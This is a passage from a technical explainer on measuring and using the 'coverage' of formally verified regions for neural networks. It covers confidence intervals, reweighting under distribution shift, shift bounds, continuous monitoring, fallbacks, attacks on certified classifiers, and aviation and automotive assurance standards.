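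K/N ± 1.96 × √[(K/N)(1 − K/N)/N]

In the example, this gives 92% ± 0.53 percentage points, or about 91.5% to 92.5%. The interval for fog alone is wider (70% to 74%) because the log has fewer foggy inputs and their results are more mixed.

The formula fails if every logged input lies in V, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The operator can instead find the largest uncovered share u that would still leave a 5% chance of logging no uncovered inputs. Solving (1 − u)ᴺ = 0.05 gives u ≈ 3/N, known as the rule of three. If none of 10,000 logged inputs is uncovered, the operator can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99.97%.

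### Two ways to overstate the evidence

Engineers can overstate coverage by counting the inputs they used to build the regions. If they store a certified ball around each logged image, every image in the log lies in a verified region by construction, even if no new image ever does. They need to set aside part of the log before building any regions and count only that part. They also can't use that part to choose between networks or region sizes, because the highest count will be partly due to luck.

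The second is to treat successive video frames as independent. Zhao and colleagues point out that the binomial model assumes this independence, but a camera that films fog in one frame will almost certainly film it in the next. 10,000 frames cover less than six minutes of video at 30 frames a second.

Suppose the log consists of 100 drives with 100 frames each. If the frames in each drive are either all covered or all uncovered, the log contains only 100 independent observations, and the interval widens to 87%–97%. For weaker dependence, a standard approximation divides N by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per drive and r is the correlation between two frames from the same drive. With r = 0.5, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and the interval is 92% ± 3.8 points.

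*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) avoids this error by scoring whole recordings instead of single frames in its main comparisons. An operator could do the same by computing coverage for each drive and basing the interval on how much coverage varies between drives.

### Reweighting the log

Now suppose that fog rises from 20% to 50% of inputs, while foggy images and clear images each look as they did before. Importance weighting gives each logged input this weight:

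w = probability of such an input in the new traffic ÷ its probability in the logged traffic

Foggy inputs get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and clear ones get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted number of covered inputs is 7,760 × 0.625 + 1,440 × 2.5 = 8,450 out of 10,000, so coverage falls to 84.5%.

The estimate is also less precise, because it depends heavily on the 2,000 foggy inputs. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is:

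n = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

This gives 10,000² ÷ 15,625 = 6,400, and an interval of 83.6% to 85.4%.

The rule of thumb ignores which inputs get the large weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) derives a variance formula that accounts for this. For the fog example, the formula gives an interval of about 83.5% to 85.5%, as wide as one from 4,600 unweighted inputs. The rule of thumb gives too narrow an interval here because the inputs with the largest weights are also the ones whose results vary most.

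Pournaderi also proves that the error in a reweighted estimate shrinks with the square root of the log's size if and only if the average squared weight is finite, whatever the largest possible weight is. If very large weights are common enough to make that average infinite, the error may shrink only with the cube root of the log's size, or even more slowly. At the cube-root rate, making the estimate ten times as precise requires 1,000 times as many inputs, compared with 100 at the square-root rate.

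Operators rarely know the weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). In the fog example, with equally many old and new images, a perfect classifier would give a foggy image a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714, so its weight would be 0.714/0.286 = 2.5. The classifier needs only the inputs, not their correct answers.

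### What carries over from conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues developed their method for conformal prediction, which adds a margin of error to a model's predictions. It uses the model's errors on labelled examples to set a margin wide enough to include, say, 90% of correct answers. Researchers call this percentage "coverage", but it is the share of correct answers that fall inside predicted ranges, while c is about inputs inside verified regions.

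The experiment used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, split at random 5,000 times. The ranges were meant to contain 90% of the correct answers and contained 90.2% when the test inputs resembled the earlier ones, but only 82.2% when the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Reweighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. These results varied more from split to split than the results without a shift. With the true weights, the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

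This reweighting also works for estimating coverage by V, with one fewer assumption. Conformal prediction under this kind of shift requires the relation between inputs and correct answers to stay the same. Coverage needs no such assumption as long as the network and V don't change, because whether an input lies in V depends only on the input.

Conformal prediction has a safeguard that a reweighted coverage figure lacks. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that the method weights the new input as well as the logged examples. If the input is so unusual that the logged examples hold less than 90% of the total weight, the method returns the whole range of possible answers, so the operator can see that the log is of no use for this input. The reweighted figure of 84.5% would not change however many new kinds of input had arrived.

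Estimated weights can hide this problem. In the wing experiment, one type of classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided this by limiting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. That keeps the calculation stable, but in a deployed system a probability of 1 may be the first sign of an input unlike anything in the log.

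### Guarantees from a limit on the shift

An operator who doesn't know the individual weights may still know a limit on how far the inputs have shifted. The simplest such limit uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one set of inputs. V is one such set, so:

new coverage ≥ old coverage − total variation distance

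In the fog example, the probability of foggy inputs rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and no other set's probability changes more. The distance is therefore 0.3, and coverage is at least 92% − 30% = 62%. This bound allows for the worst case, in which 30% of the traffic moves from covered to uncovered inputs. Coverage actually falls by only 7.5 points, because the 30% moves from clear weather, where coverage is 97%, to fog, where it is 72%.

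A cap on the weights gives a better result. If no input has become more than B times as likely as before, neither has the whole set of uncovered inputs:

new uncovered share ≤ B × old uncovered share

With B = 2.5, the uncovered share is at most 2.5 × 8% = 20%, so coverage is at least 80%. The true uncovered share is 15.5%, because among the uncovered inputs only the foggy ones became 2.5 times as likely. Both guarantees start from the measured coverage of 92%, which is uncertain. If the operator uses the lower end of the interval, 91.5%, they fall to 61.5% and about 79%.

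*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a third guarantee from the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If only the mix of input kinds changes, H² is 1 minus the sum of √(old share × new share) over the kinds. For the fog example, H² is 1 − √0.4 − √0.1, or about 0.051, and the paper's formula gives a coverage of at least 67%.

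| Method | What the operator must know | New coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Weight of each input | 84.5% (estimate) | Ignores inputs of a kind missing from the log |
| Density-ratio cap | Largest weight | At least 80% | One new kind of input makes the cap infinite |
| Hellinger distance | One distance | At least 67% | Hard to estimate; useless without overlap |
| Total variation | One distance | At least 62% | Hard to estimate; useless without overlap |

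Weber and colleagues designed their bound for a classifier's error rate, but it treats the network as a black box and applies to any loss with a known maximum. It therefore also applies to coverage if the loss is 1 for an input outside V and 0 for an input inside it. They computed bounds for networks as large as an ImageNet classifier and tested some of them against actual shifts. In one test, they trained a network to sort handwritten digits into two groups by colour, then swapped the colours on a share of the images. For a network with no errors before the swap, the bound on the new error rate equals the share of swapped images. The actual error rate is the same if the network gets every swapped image wrong, so the bound can be exact in the worst case.

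The distances are hard to estimate. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from real data remains "largely an open problem". Without an estimate, an operator can say only what would follow if the shift were no larger than an assumed limit.

### Small movements and margins inside V

Total variation can also be too large to be useful when the change is harmless. If an ageing sensor adds 0.001 to every reading, the new readings may have no exact counterpart among the old ones. The distance is then 1, and the guaranteed coverage is zero. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* uses Wasserstein distances for this reason. They measure how far inputs have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.

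For coverage, this approach requires a margin. If every input moves by at most ε, an input that was at least ε inside V stays in V. An input's depth in a stored box is its distance to the nearest side. For example, the point (0.25, 0.6) has a depth of 0.05 in a box that spans 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and 0.4 to 0.9 in the second.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, analyse shifts in which most inputs move by at most ε while a share ρ may turn into anything at all. They derive the worst case for a conformal score. If the score is an input's depth inside V, their result becomes:

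new coverage ≥ share of old inputs at least ε inside V − ρ

Suppose 8,900 of the 10,000 logged inputs lie inside V, at least 0.1 from its boundary. If every input moves by at most 0.1, coverage stays at or above 89%. If up to 2% of inputs may also be replaced by arbitrary new ones, coverage stays at or above 87%. When inputs can't move (ε = 0), this guarantee reduces to the total variation bound. Unlike a density-ratio cap, it allows for inputs that never appeared in the log, provided the operator can limit their share.

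Often an operator can limit only how far inputs move on average. If the average is 0.01, at most a tenth of inputs can move by 0.1 or more. So if 89% of inputs start at least 0.1 inside the verified regions, coverage after the change is at least 89% − 10% = 79%. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) gives the exact worst case, which is generally less severe than this bound. The worst-case coverage equals the coverage you would get by leaving the inputs where they were and enlarging the uncovered part of the input space by a fixed margin in every direction.

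If a system certifies images on arrival, the margin for changes in the inputs has to come from the certified radius. With a Lipschitz certifier, moving an image by ε reduces its certified radius by at most ε. To guarantee a radius of 0.14 after a movement of 0.05, the operator would count the logged images that are certified at a radius of 0.19.

None of this helps much with fog, which can change an image by far more than the usual certified radii. With ε that large, few or no logged images are deep enough inside V, and the guarantee drops to zero.

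Distances suited to the disturbance work better. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* measures a colour shift by how much it scales the red, green and blue values, so a large change in pixel values can be a small distance. The system applies a random colour shift to each image before classifying it, which makes expected accuracy change gradually. If the average shift in the traffic is half the standard deviation of the random shift, accuracy falls by at most 20 percentage points. This result does not apply directly to membership in V, which changes abruptly at the edge of V. It would apply if the system added the same random shift before checking membership, but coverage would then refer to the shifted images.

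In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) use a Wasserstein distance to bound the loss of conformal coverage, and they separate the effect of changes in the inputs from the effect of changes in the correct answers. They train the model to reduce the bound and report gaps of 3.2% between intended and actual coverage on six data sets. Only the effect of changes in the inputs is relevant to V.

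### Inputs that the log never contained

Reweighting fails most seriously when the new inputs include kinds absent from the log. Suppose the new fog is much denser than any in the log, and only 40% of the foggy images lie in V. Coverage is then 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 40% = 68.5%, but an operator who weights by "fog" and "clear" still calculates 84.5%. No choice of weights could correct this, because the log contains no dense fog to weight. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) makes the same point about training, where guarantees based on importance weights typically become vacuous if the old data don't cover all the new inputs.

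The density-ratio cap becomes infinite in this case, so it guarantees nothing. The total variation bound still holds, but half of the traffic is now of a kind that never occurred before, so the distance is 0.5 and the guarantee is only 42%. An operator who assumed that the fog was the same as before would use 0.3 and wrongly guarantee 62%. Coverage does reach 62% here, but it would not if V contained less than 27% of the dense fog.

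Counting new inputs avoids all of these assumptions. Checking a random sample of 1,000 images from the new traffic against V would give an interval of about ±2.2 points at 84.5% coverage, and matching the precision of the reweighted log would take about 4,600 images. The resulting estimate would also include the effect of any fog denser than before.

Reweighting is worthwhile in conformal prediction because new inputs are much easier to get than their correct answers. For coverage, anyone with enough new inputs to estimate the weights can usually check those inputs against V instead. Reweighting is still useful for forecasting coverage, such as next winter's, and for systems that certify each input on arrival with a slow verifier, whose operators may prefer to reuse old results.

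### Monitoring coverage continuously

An operator will probably want to update the count as inputs arrive and raise an alarm if coverage falls too low. Ordinary confidence intervals are unsuitable for this because each new check is another chance for a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with simulated data whose average never changed. They computed a lower limit that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. It met this target when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as data accumulated, the chance of at least one error soon exceeded 10%.

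A confidence sequence solves the problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each input, that all contain the true value simultaneously with the stated probability, so the operator can check as often as they like and stop at any time. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops one way to construct such a sequence, which treats the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle to detect when a deployed model exceeds a limit on its risk.

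An operator who wants an alarm if coverage falls below 90% can keep a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.45 for each uncovered input and by 0.95 for each covered one. If coverage is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many inputs arrive. If coverage is higher, the chance is lower. An operator who raises the alarm when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

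With coverage at 84.5%, the gambler typically reaches 20 units after about 210 inputs. But if coverage was 92% for the previous 1,000 inputs, the gambler will have lost almost everything and will need about 1,400 inputs at 84.5% to reach 20. A confidence sequence for the average since monitoring began is also slow to detect a drop. After 10,000 inputs at 92%, the average would take another 3,600 inputs at 84.5% to fall below 90%.

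As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with each input and raising the alarm when any test succeeds. If a test succeeds when its gambler reaches 10,000 units, false alarms are at least 10,000 inputs apart on average, and the drop to 84.5% takes about 650 inputs to detect. A drop to 60% would take about 80. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

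Dependent inputs are a problem here too. If a car drives into a fog bank, 25 uncovered frames in a row would increase a gambler's wealth from one unit to more than 10,000 in less than a second. To monitor average coverage over many drives, an operator should therefore feed in one random frame per drive, or the result for a whole drive.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on CIFAR-10 photographs with three strengths of artificial fog. They monitored how often a classifier's set of candidate labels missed the correct one, and treated an increase of five percentage points as harmful. Only the heaviest fog consistently triggered the alarm. The experiment needed the correct label for each image, but the method works for any loss with a known maximum. It can therefore also monitor coverage without labels, using a loss of 1 for each input outside V.

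Monitoring accuracy without labels is harder. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes methods that replace the unknown loss with a proxy computed from the inputs and the model. These methods help only if the proxy is related to the model's actual errors.

### Changes that leave coverage the same

Total coverage can stay the same even when the inputs change. In the fog example, coverage in clear weather could rise from 97% to 100% while coverage in fog falls from 72% to 60%. The total would still be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%, but the system would hand over to its fallback in 40% of foggy cases instead of 28%. Measuring coverage separately for each kind of weather would reveal this.

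Inputs can also shift from one part of V to another, including to regions where the certified answer is wrong. For example, images of a new road sign design could all fall inside the region certified for a different sign. They would all count as covered, and the coverage figure might rise.

The correct answer may change while the inputs stay almost the same. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the inputs move by an arbitrarily small amount while the correct label changes from 0 to 1 for all of them. A network that always answers 0 is then wrong on every input, having been right on every input before. Something similar could happen to a chatbot's filter if a new law required the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine in reply to more kinds of question. Users would send the same messages, which would fall in the same boxes, but some of the certified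 answers would now be wrong. To detect this, an operator needs people to label a sample of recent inputs, including inputs inside V.

A coverage estimate can also become invalid when the network changes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends continuous monitoring to models that keep adapting to their inputs. Such a model might stay accurate when the inputs shift, but a certificate applies only to the network that the verifier checked. After an update, a monitor that still uses the stored regions would count inputs in them as covered, even though the proofs may no longer hold.

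## What a coverage figure supports in a safety argument

Coverage describes the inputs a system receives, whereas a safety argument is about how often the system fails. To connect the two, engineers can split the chance of failure into a part inside V and a part outside it. If f_in is the failure rate on covered inputs and f_out the rate on uncovered ones, the chance of failure on the next input is:

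P(failure) = c × f_in + (1 − c) × f_out

If the proofs make f_in zero, the chance of failure is at most 1 − c, even if the network fails on every uncovered input. But a certificate doesn't always make f_in zero. The image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues certified on arrival provide real figures, if every misclassified test image counts as a failure:

| Data set | Coverage | Errors inside V (share of all images) | Errors outside V (share of all images) | All errors |
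|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 4.1% | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 10.2% | 32.1% | 42.3% |

Between a fifth and two fifths of the errors occur on images with valid certificates.

### What has to hold inside V

The proof must concern the property that safety requires. Most certificates for classifiers prove local robustness, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses makes a prediction stable but does not guarantee that it is correct. Proving correctness would require access to the true answer while the system runs, which no current method has. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a classifier that assigns the same class to every input. This classifier is useless, but its coverage is 100% because no change to an input changes its answer.

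The required answer must also be the same throughout the region. Suppose a car has to brake for anything less than 50 m ahead, and a region covers distances from 40 to 60 m. A verifier could correctly prove that the network never brakes in this region, and the car would hit an obstacle at 45 m. Zhao and colleagues relied on a minimum distance between classes to avoid this problem in their cells.

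The deployed network must behave like the one the verifier checked. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds the results. Rounding can make the output depend on the order of operations. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order between runs. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

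Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular numerical precision or order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A network trained without such hidden behaviour is less exposed, because rounding normally changes its scores only slightly. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible remedy because its rounding errors have a known limit. The verifier must also be free of bugs like those Tobler and colleagues found in an earlier certifier.

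Finally, the system needs correct sensor readings to check whether an input lies in the verified set V. If a distance sensor reports 80 m when the obstacle is 40 m away, the reading may lie in a region where the network is proven not to brake, as it should for an obstacle 80 m away. If the error never exceeds 5 m, engineers can count only readings at least 5 m inside a region, but this reduces coverage. A region spanning 20 m shrinks to 10 m and loses half its inputs if they are evenly spread.

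If these conditions sometimes fail, that limits how much extra coverage can reduce risk. At 99.99% coverage, a sensor that gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 10,000 inputs can cause as many failures as all the uncovered inputs together.

### Uncovered inputs per hour and per run

A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. The table shows how many of these are uncovered at different levels of coverage c, and the chance that a run of 1,000 decisions (100 seconds) stays entirely inside V. The last column assumes that the decisions are independent, so the chance is c¹⁰⁰⁰.

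| Coverage | Uncovered inputs per hour | Chance that 1,000 steps all stay inside V |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 360 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 36 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 3.6 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.36 | 99% |

Successive inputs are rarely independent. If uncovered inputs come in stretches of 100, coverage of 99.9% means one ten-second stretch about every 2.8 hours, and a run of 1,000 steps has about a 99% chance of staying inside V. Such stretches are rarer than isolated gaps but harder to handle, because a car can safely repeat its last steering command for a tenth of a second but not for ten seconds.

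Whether 36 uncovered inputs an hour is acceptable depends on f_out. Ghalan and colleagues cite an interstate highway with one fatal accident per 662 million km. At 100 km/h, a car would take 6.62 million hours to drive that far, and at 99.9% coverage its network would receive about 240 million uncovered inputs. To match the highway's fatal accident rate, the network could cause a fatal accident on at most one in 240 million of these inputs, even if it never failed inside V.

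Engineers who know nothing about f_out could instead assume the worst, that every uncovered input is fatal. They would then need at most one uncovered input in 240 billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 720 billion independent logged inputs, all of them covered, or about 2 billion km of driving. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate an improvement on the existing road safety record by driving alone. A proof removes the need to test inside V, but engineers still have to measure coverage on the road. A practical safety argument therefore needs separate evidence about uncovered inputs.

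### When the dangerous inputs are the uncovered ones

Average coverage is misleading if hazards are concentrated outside V. In this invented example, one decision in a thousand is critical, such as when a child steps into the road:

| Decisions | Number | In V | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 999,000 | 998,900 | 99.99% |
| Critical | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

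Proofs cover 99.9% of the network's decisions, including 998,900 of the 999,000 routine ones but only 100 of the 1,000 critical ones. If a wrong critical decision does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong routine one, engineers could give each critical input 1,000 times the weight. Weighted coverage would then be (998,900 + 100 × 1,000) ÷ (999,000 + 1,000 × 1,000), or 55%.

This pattern is plausible because verifiers have the most trouble where a small change in the input should change the decision, as Damour and colleagues found with ACAS Xu's turn advisories. But if most uncovered frames come from a parked car at night, average coverage makes the system look worse than it is.

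### Coverage with a fallback

A trusted fallback makes the decisions outside V, so the network's failures there no longer matter. The second term becomes (1 − c) × f_fallback, where f_fallback is the fallback's failure rate when it takes over. If the fallback never fails, the system is equally safe at any coverage, including zero.

Coverage then measures availability, or how often the system can use its network. If the fallback is an emergency stop, 36 stops an hour would make a car unusable even if each stop were safe. If the fallback is a person, 36 handovers an hour would leave that person little time for anything else. For ACAS Xu, where the fallback is the original table, the system needs more memory when coverage is lower. *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from ANITI, a research institute in Toulouse, reports that verifiers proved about 93% of the boxes for two networks when both aircraft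 speeds could vary. The table would handle the remaining 7% or so.

If the fallback is imperfect, coverage also affects safety. For example, a fallback that fails once in 100,000 takeovers and takes over 36 times an hour will fail about once every 2,800 hours. Reducing the uncovered share by a factor of ten lowers the failure rate as much as making the fallback ten times as reliable.

This calculation needs the fallback's failure rate on the uncovered inputs, which may be much higher than its average rate. Fog could push a camera network's inputs outside V and also blind a backup camera. If the backup fails in one fog takeover in 100 and all 36 hourly takeovers happen in fog, the system fails about once every three hours.

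### From single decisions to sequences

Even 100% coverage doesn't guarantee safety if each certificate is about a single decision. Suppose a verifier proves that the steering is never wrong by more than half a degree on any frame. In the simulated car that Ghalan and colleagues studied, a constant error of half a degree would take the car to the edge of its lane in 2.4 seconds. The car could therefore leave its lane while every certificate still held. Similarly, proofs about single ACAS Xu advisories don't rule out the near collisions that Bak and Tran found.

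A proof about sequences has to account for how the system's actions change its next input. A common method is to find a set of safe states whose next states are also in the set, so a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

For example, suppose a neural network sets a heater to on or off once a minute. The temperature rises by up to half a degree a minute when the heater is on and falls by up to half a degree a minute when it is off. A verifier proves that the network always switches the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 23. A room that starts between 18 and 24 degrees then stays in that range, because it can't get colder below 19 degrees or warmer above 23, and from anywhere in between it can move by at most half a degree before the network sets the heater again.

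This proof shows that no other temperatures can occur, so it doesn't need a measurement of past traffic. But it depends on an accurate description of the room. If somebody opens a window in winter, the temperature may fall even with the heater on, and the proof no longer applies.

Camera systems are harder, because no simple formula connects the car's position to the image. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite studies that derive guarantees for a whole vision-based system, with stronger guarantees when perception is more accurate. They add that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust. Certificates for single images may therefore indirectly support a system-level argument, but this link is a correlation and not part of the proof.

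### Attackers choose their inputs

Coverage is a probability over ordinary traffic, so it doesn't apply to inputs chosen by an attacker. Even if 99.9% of normal inputs lie in V, an attacker can send an uncovered one every time. A fallback would catch these inputs, but Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful. For example, an attacker could do damage by forcing a car into an emergency stop, even without fooling the network.

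Attackers may also succeed inside V. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that it may currently offer more "security theater" than protection. They define a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If someone has already altered an image so that the network misclassifies it, the system may certify the wrong answer, and the radius is then a lower bound on the distance to the nearest correctly classified input. A certificate therefore can't show whether an input has been attacked.

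They also argue that attackers needn't change images in the way the certificate assumes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if all of them change by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers changes of only up to about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by eight steps moves the image by 1.74, well outside that radius. Rotating an image can move it even further. Certificates may also help attackers, because the radius indicates how far they have to move an image, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing the radius only to trusted users.

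Mangal and colleagues had argued the opposite two years earlier, and their argument answers some of these points. They prove that if images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, an attacker who can move inputs by at most ε can't push a classifier's accuracy below its certified accuracy at radius ε. They also prove that if an arriving input passes a check at radius ε, such an attacker can't have changed the network's answer. The original image lies within ε of the altered one, so the network gives both the same class.

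These results are compatible with Cullen and colleagues' account of certified attacks, because such attacks need a change larger than the radius the system checks. They accept that the answer stays constant for an attacker with a known limit. The disagreement is about whether real attackers have one. Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, while Cullen and colleagues emphasise that an attacker needs only one change that works.

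Cullen and colleagues also answer the objection that partial protection is better than none, arguing that a "guarantee" could make operators neglect other precautions. This is possible, but they offer no evidence that it has happened, and they call for research on how users understand such guarantees. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were not widely adopted, which means few operators could have become complacent in this way. Another objection is that certification research is still aimed at technical users. Cullen and colleagues answer that others in a company may misread the results unless researchers state the limits clearly.

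Some researchers are working on certificates for inputs that may already have been attacked. *MRCert* (2026) considers attackers who replace a small square of an image, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and warns that they can produce images that receive both a wrong answer and a certificate. On ImageNet, its guaranteed performance on attacked images is better than that of an earlier method, VOT, by 8.2% for one patch size and 3.5% for the other. On clean images, it is 1.7% worse for the larger patch size.

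### What aviation and automotive guidance asks for

Engineers usually present the evidence for a system in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Ghalan and colleagues say that formal verification can be one part of a safety case but can't replace it. They also warn that "certified" in verification research doesn't mean a regulator has approved anything.

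The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "coverage" in another sense. Its guidance, quoted in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), asks for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The guidance doesn't settle how to show that the coverage is complete enough. Stefani and colleagues propose dividing the domain into bins, removing combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and testing every remaining bin at least once. For a system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, the removal step eliminated about 60% of the combinations.

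Each bin counts equally here, however rarely aircraft enter it, so common situations can't mask a gap in a rare emergency as they can in c. But a single test proves nothing about the rest of its bin, and Stefani and colleagues say that such coverage is a prerequisite for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Certificates for whole bins would be much stronger evidence. If every bin had one, V would contain the entire domain, and coverage would be 100% as long as the inputs stayed within that domain.

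Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, also deals with changes after approval. If an airport function moves to a different airport, the developer has to consider the new operating conditions and collect data for them. If the same model moves to a different computer, most of the evidence about its training carries over, but all the implementation objectives apply again. A coverage figure likewise applies only if the inputs resemble those it was measured on and the deployed arithmetic matches the verified network.

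In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects more generally, including robustness testing, representative data, validation in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and monitoring for changes in the data after deployment. The paper sets no numerical threshold for any of these. EASA says the effort should be in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

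The rules are still developing. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act that could later extend to more areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each area. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation that may run without a person present. The comment period ended on 12 August.

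An industry standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning is also late. SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 working group are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. They opened a draft for comments in August 2025, when slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft in December 2026, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and example uses are due in mid-2027.

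*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* proposes a way to apply the standard to ACAS Xu. It organises evidence from the networks' development into argument patterns based on an early draft of the standard. According to its disclaimer, parts of the argument may have to change to fit the final version.

Ghalan and colleagues describe four standards for cars. ISO 26262 covers components whose possible failures engineers can list, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the safety argument to AI components, and UL 4600, in its 2023 version, extends it to autonomous products as a whole. Ghalan and colleagues see a difficulty in that all four rely on engineers being able to list what might go wrong, which is hardest for the networks that drive best, the ones that turn camera images directly into driving commands.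 A certificate can help because it covers all the inputs in a region without anyone listing them, but somebody still has to define the region.

### The dispute over proof-based assurance

Supporters of proofs start from the limits of testing. Ghalan and colleagues argue that a disturbance such as fog can have infinitely many strengths, but tests can cover only finitely many. As precedent, they cite the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating system kernel, which both have machine-checked proofs. However, those programs follow explicit rules, unlike neural networks.

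Mangal and colleagues argue for certification on security grounds. Attackers have repeatedly broken defences that researchers had tested only against known attacks, whereas a certificate also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within its limits. Mangal and colleagues also argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy, contrary to what many researchers believe, because if the classes are far enough apart, there is always a function that is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify. They acknowledge that training may not find this function, and recommend training networks for certification from the start instead of verifying them afterwards.

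The reasons for caution concern the network and the disturbances that the proofs describe. Szász and colleagues support the goal of guaranteeing that deployed networks are safe, but say that every leading verifier they know of falls short because it verifies an idealised network. Ghalan and colleagues also support verification, but conclude that the main obstacle is describing the disturbance mathematically rather than computing the proof.

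Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define when two images mean the same thing to a person. A second network could assess the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make a proof that relied on the second network worthless. This is partly why they defend simple pixel distances, which at least have an exact definition.

Proofs about sequences also need a model of the world, and that model may be wrong. The braking proofs by Akinwande and colleagues, for example, apply only to images from their learned camera model. Both requirements are easier to meet for ACAS Xu, because the table specifies which advisories are acceptable and a few equations describe how aircraft move. However, a pilot may still respond late or not at all.

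A chatbot has no comparable table, so even with a verified filter, people have to decide which messages are harmful. A proof that a general-purpose AI system never causes serious harm would require a formal definition of serious harm and a model of how the system's outputs affect readers, and faster verifiers would not provide either one.
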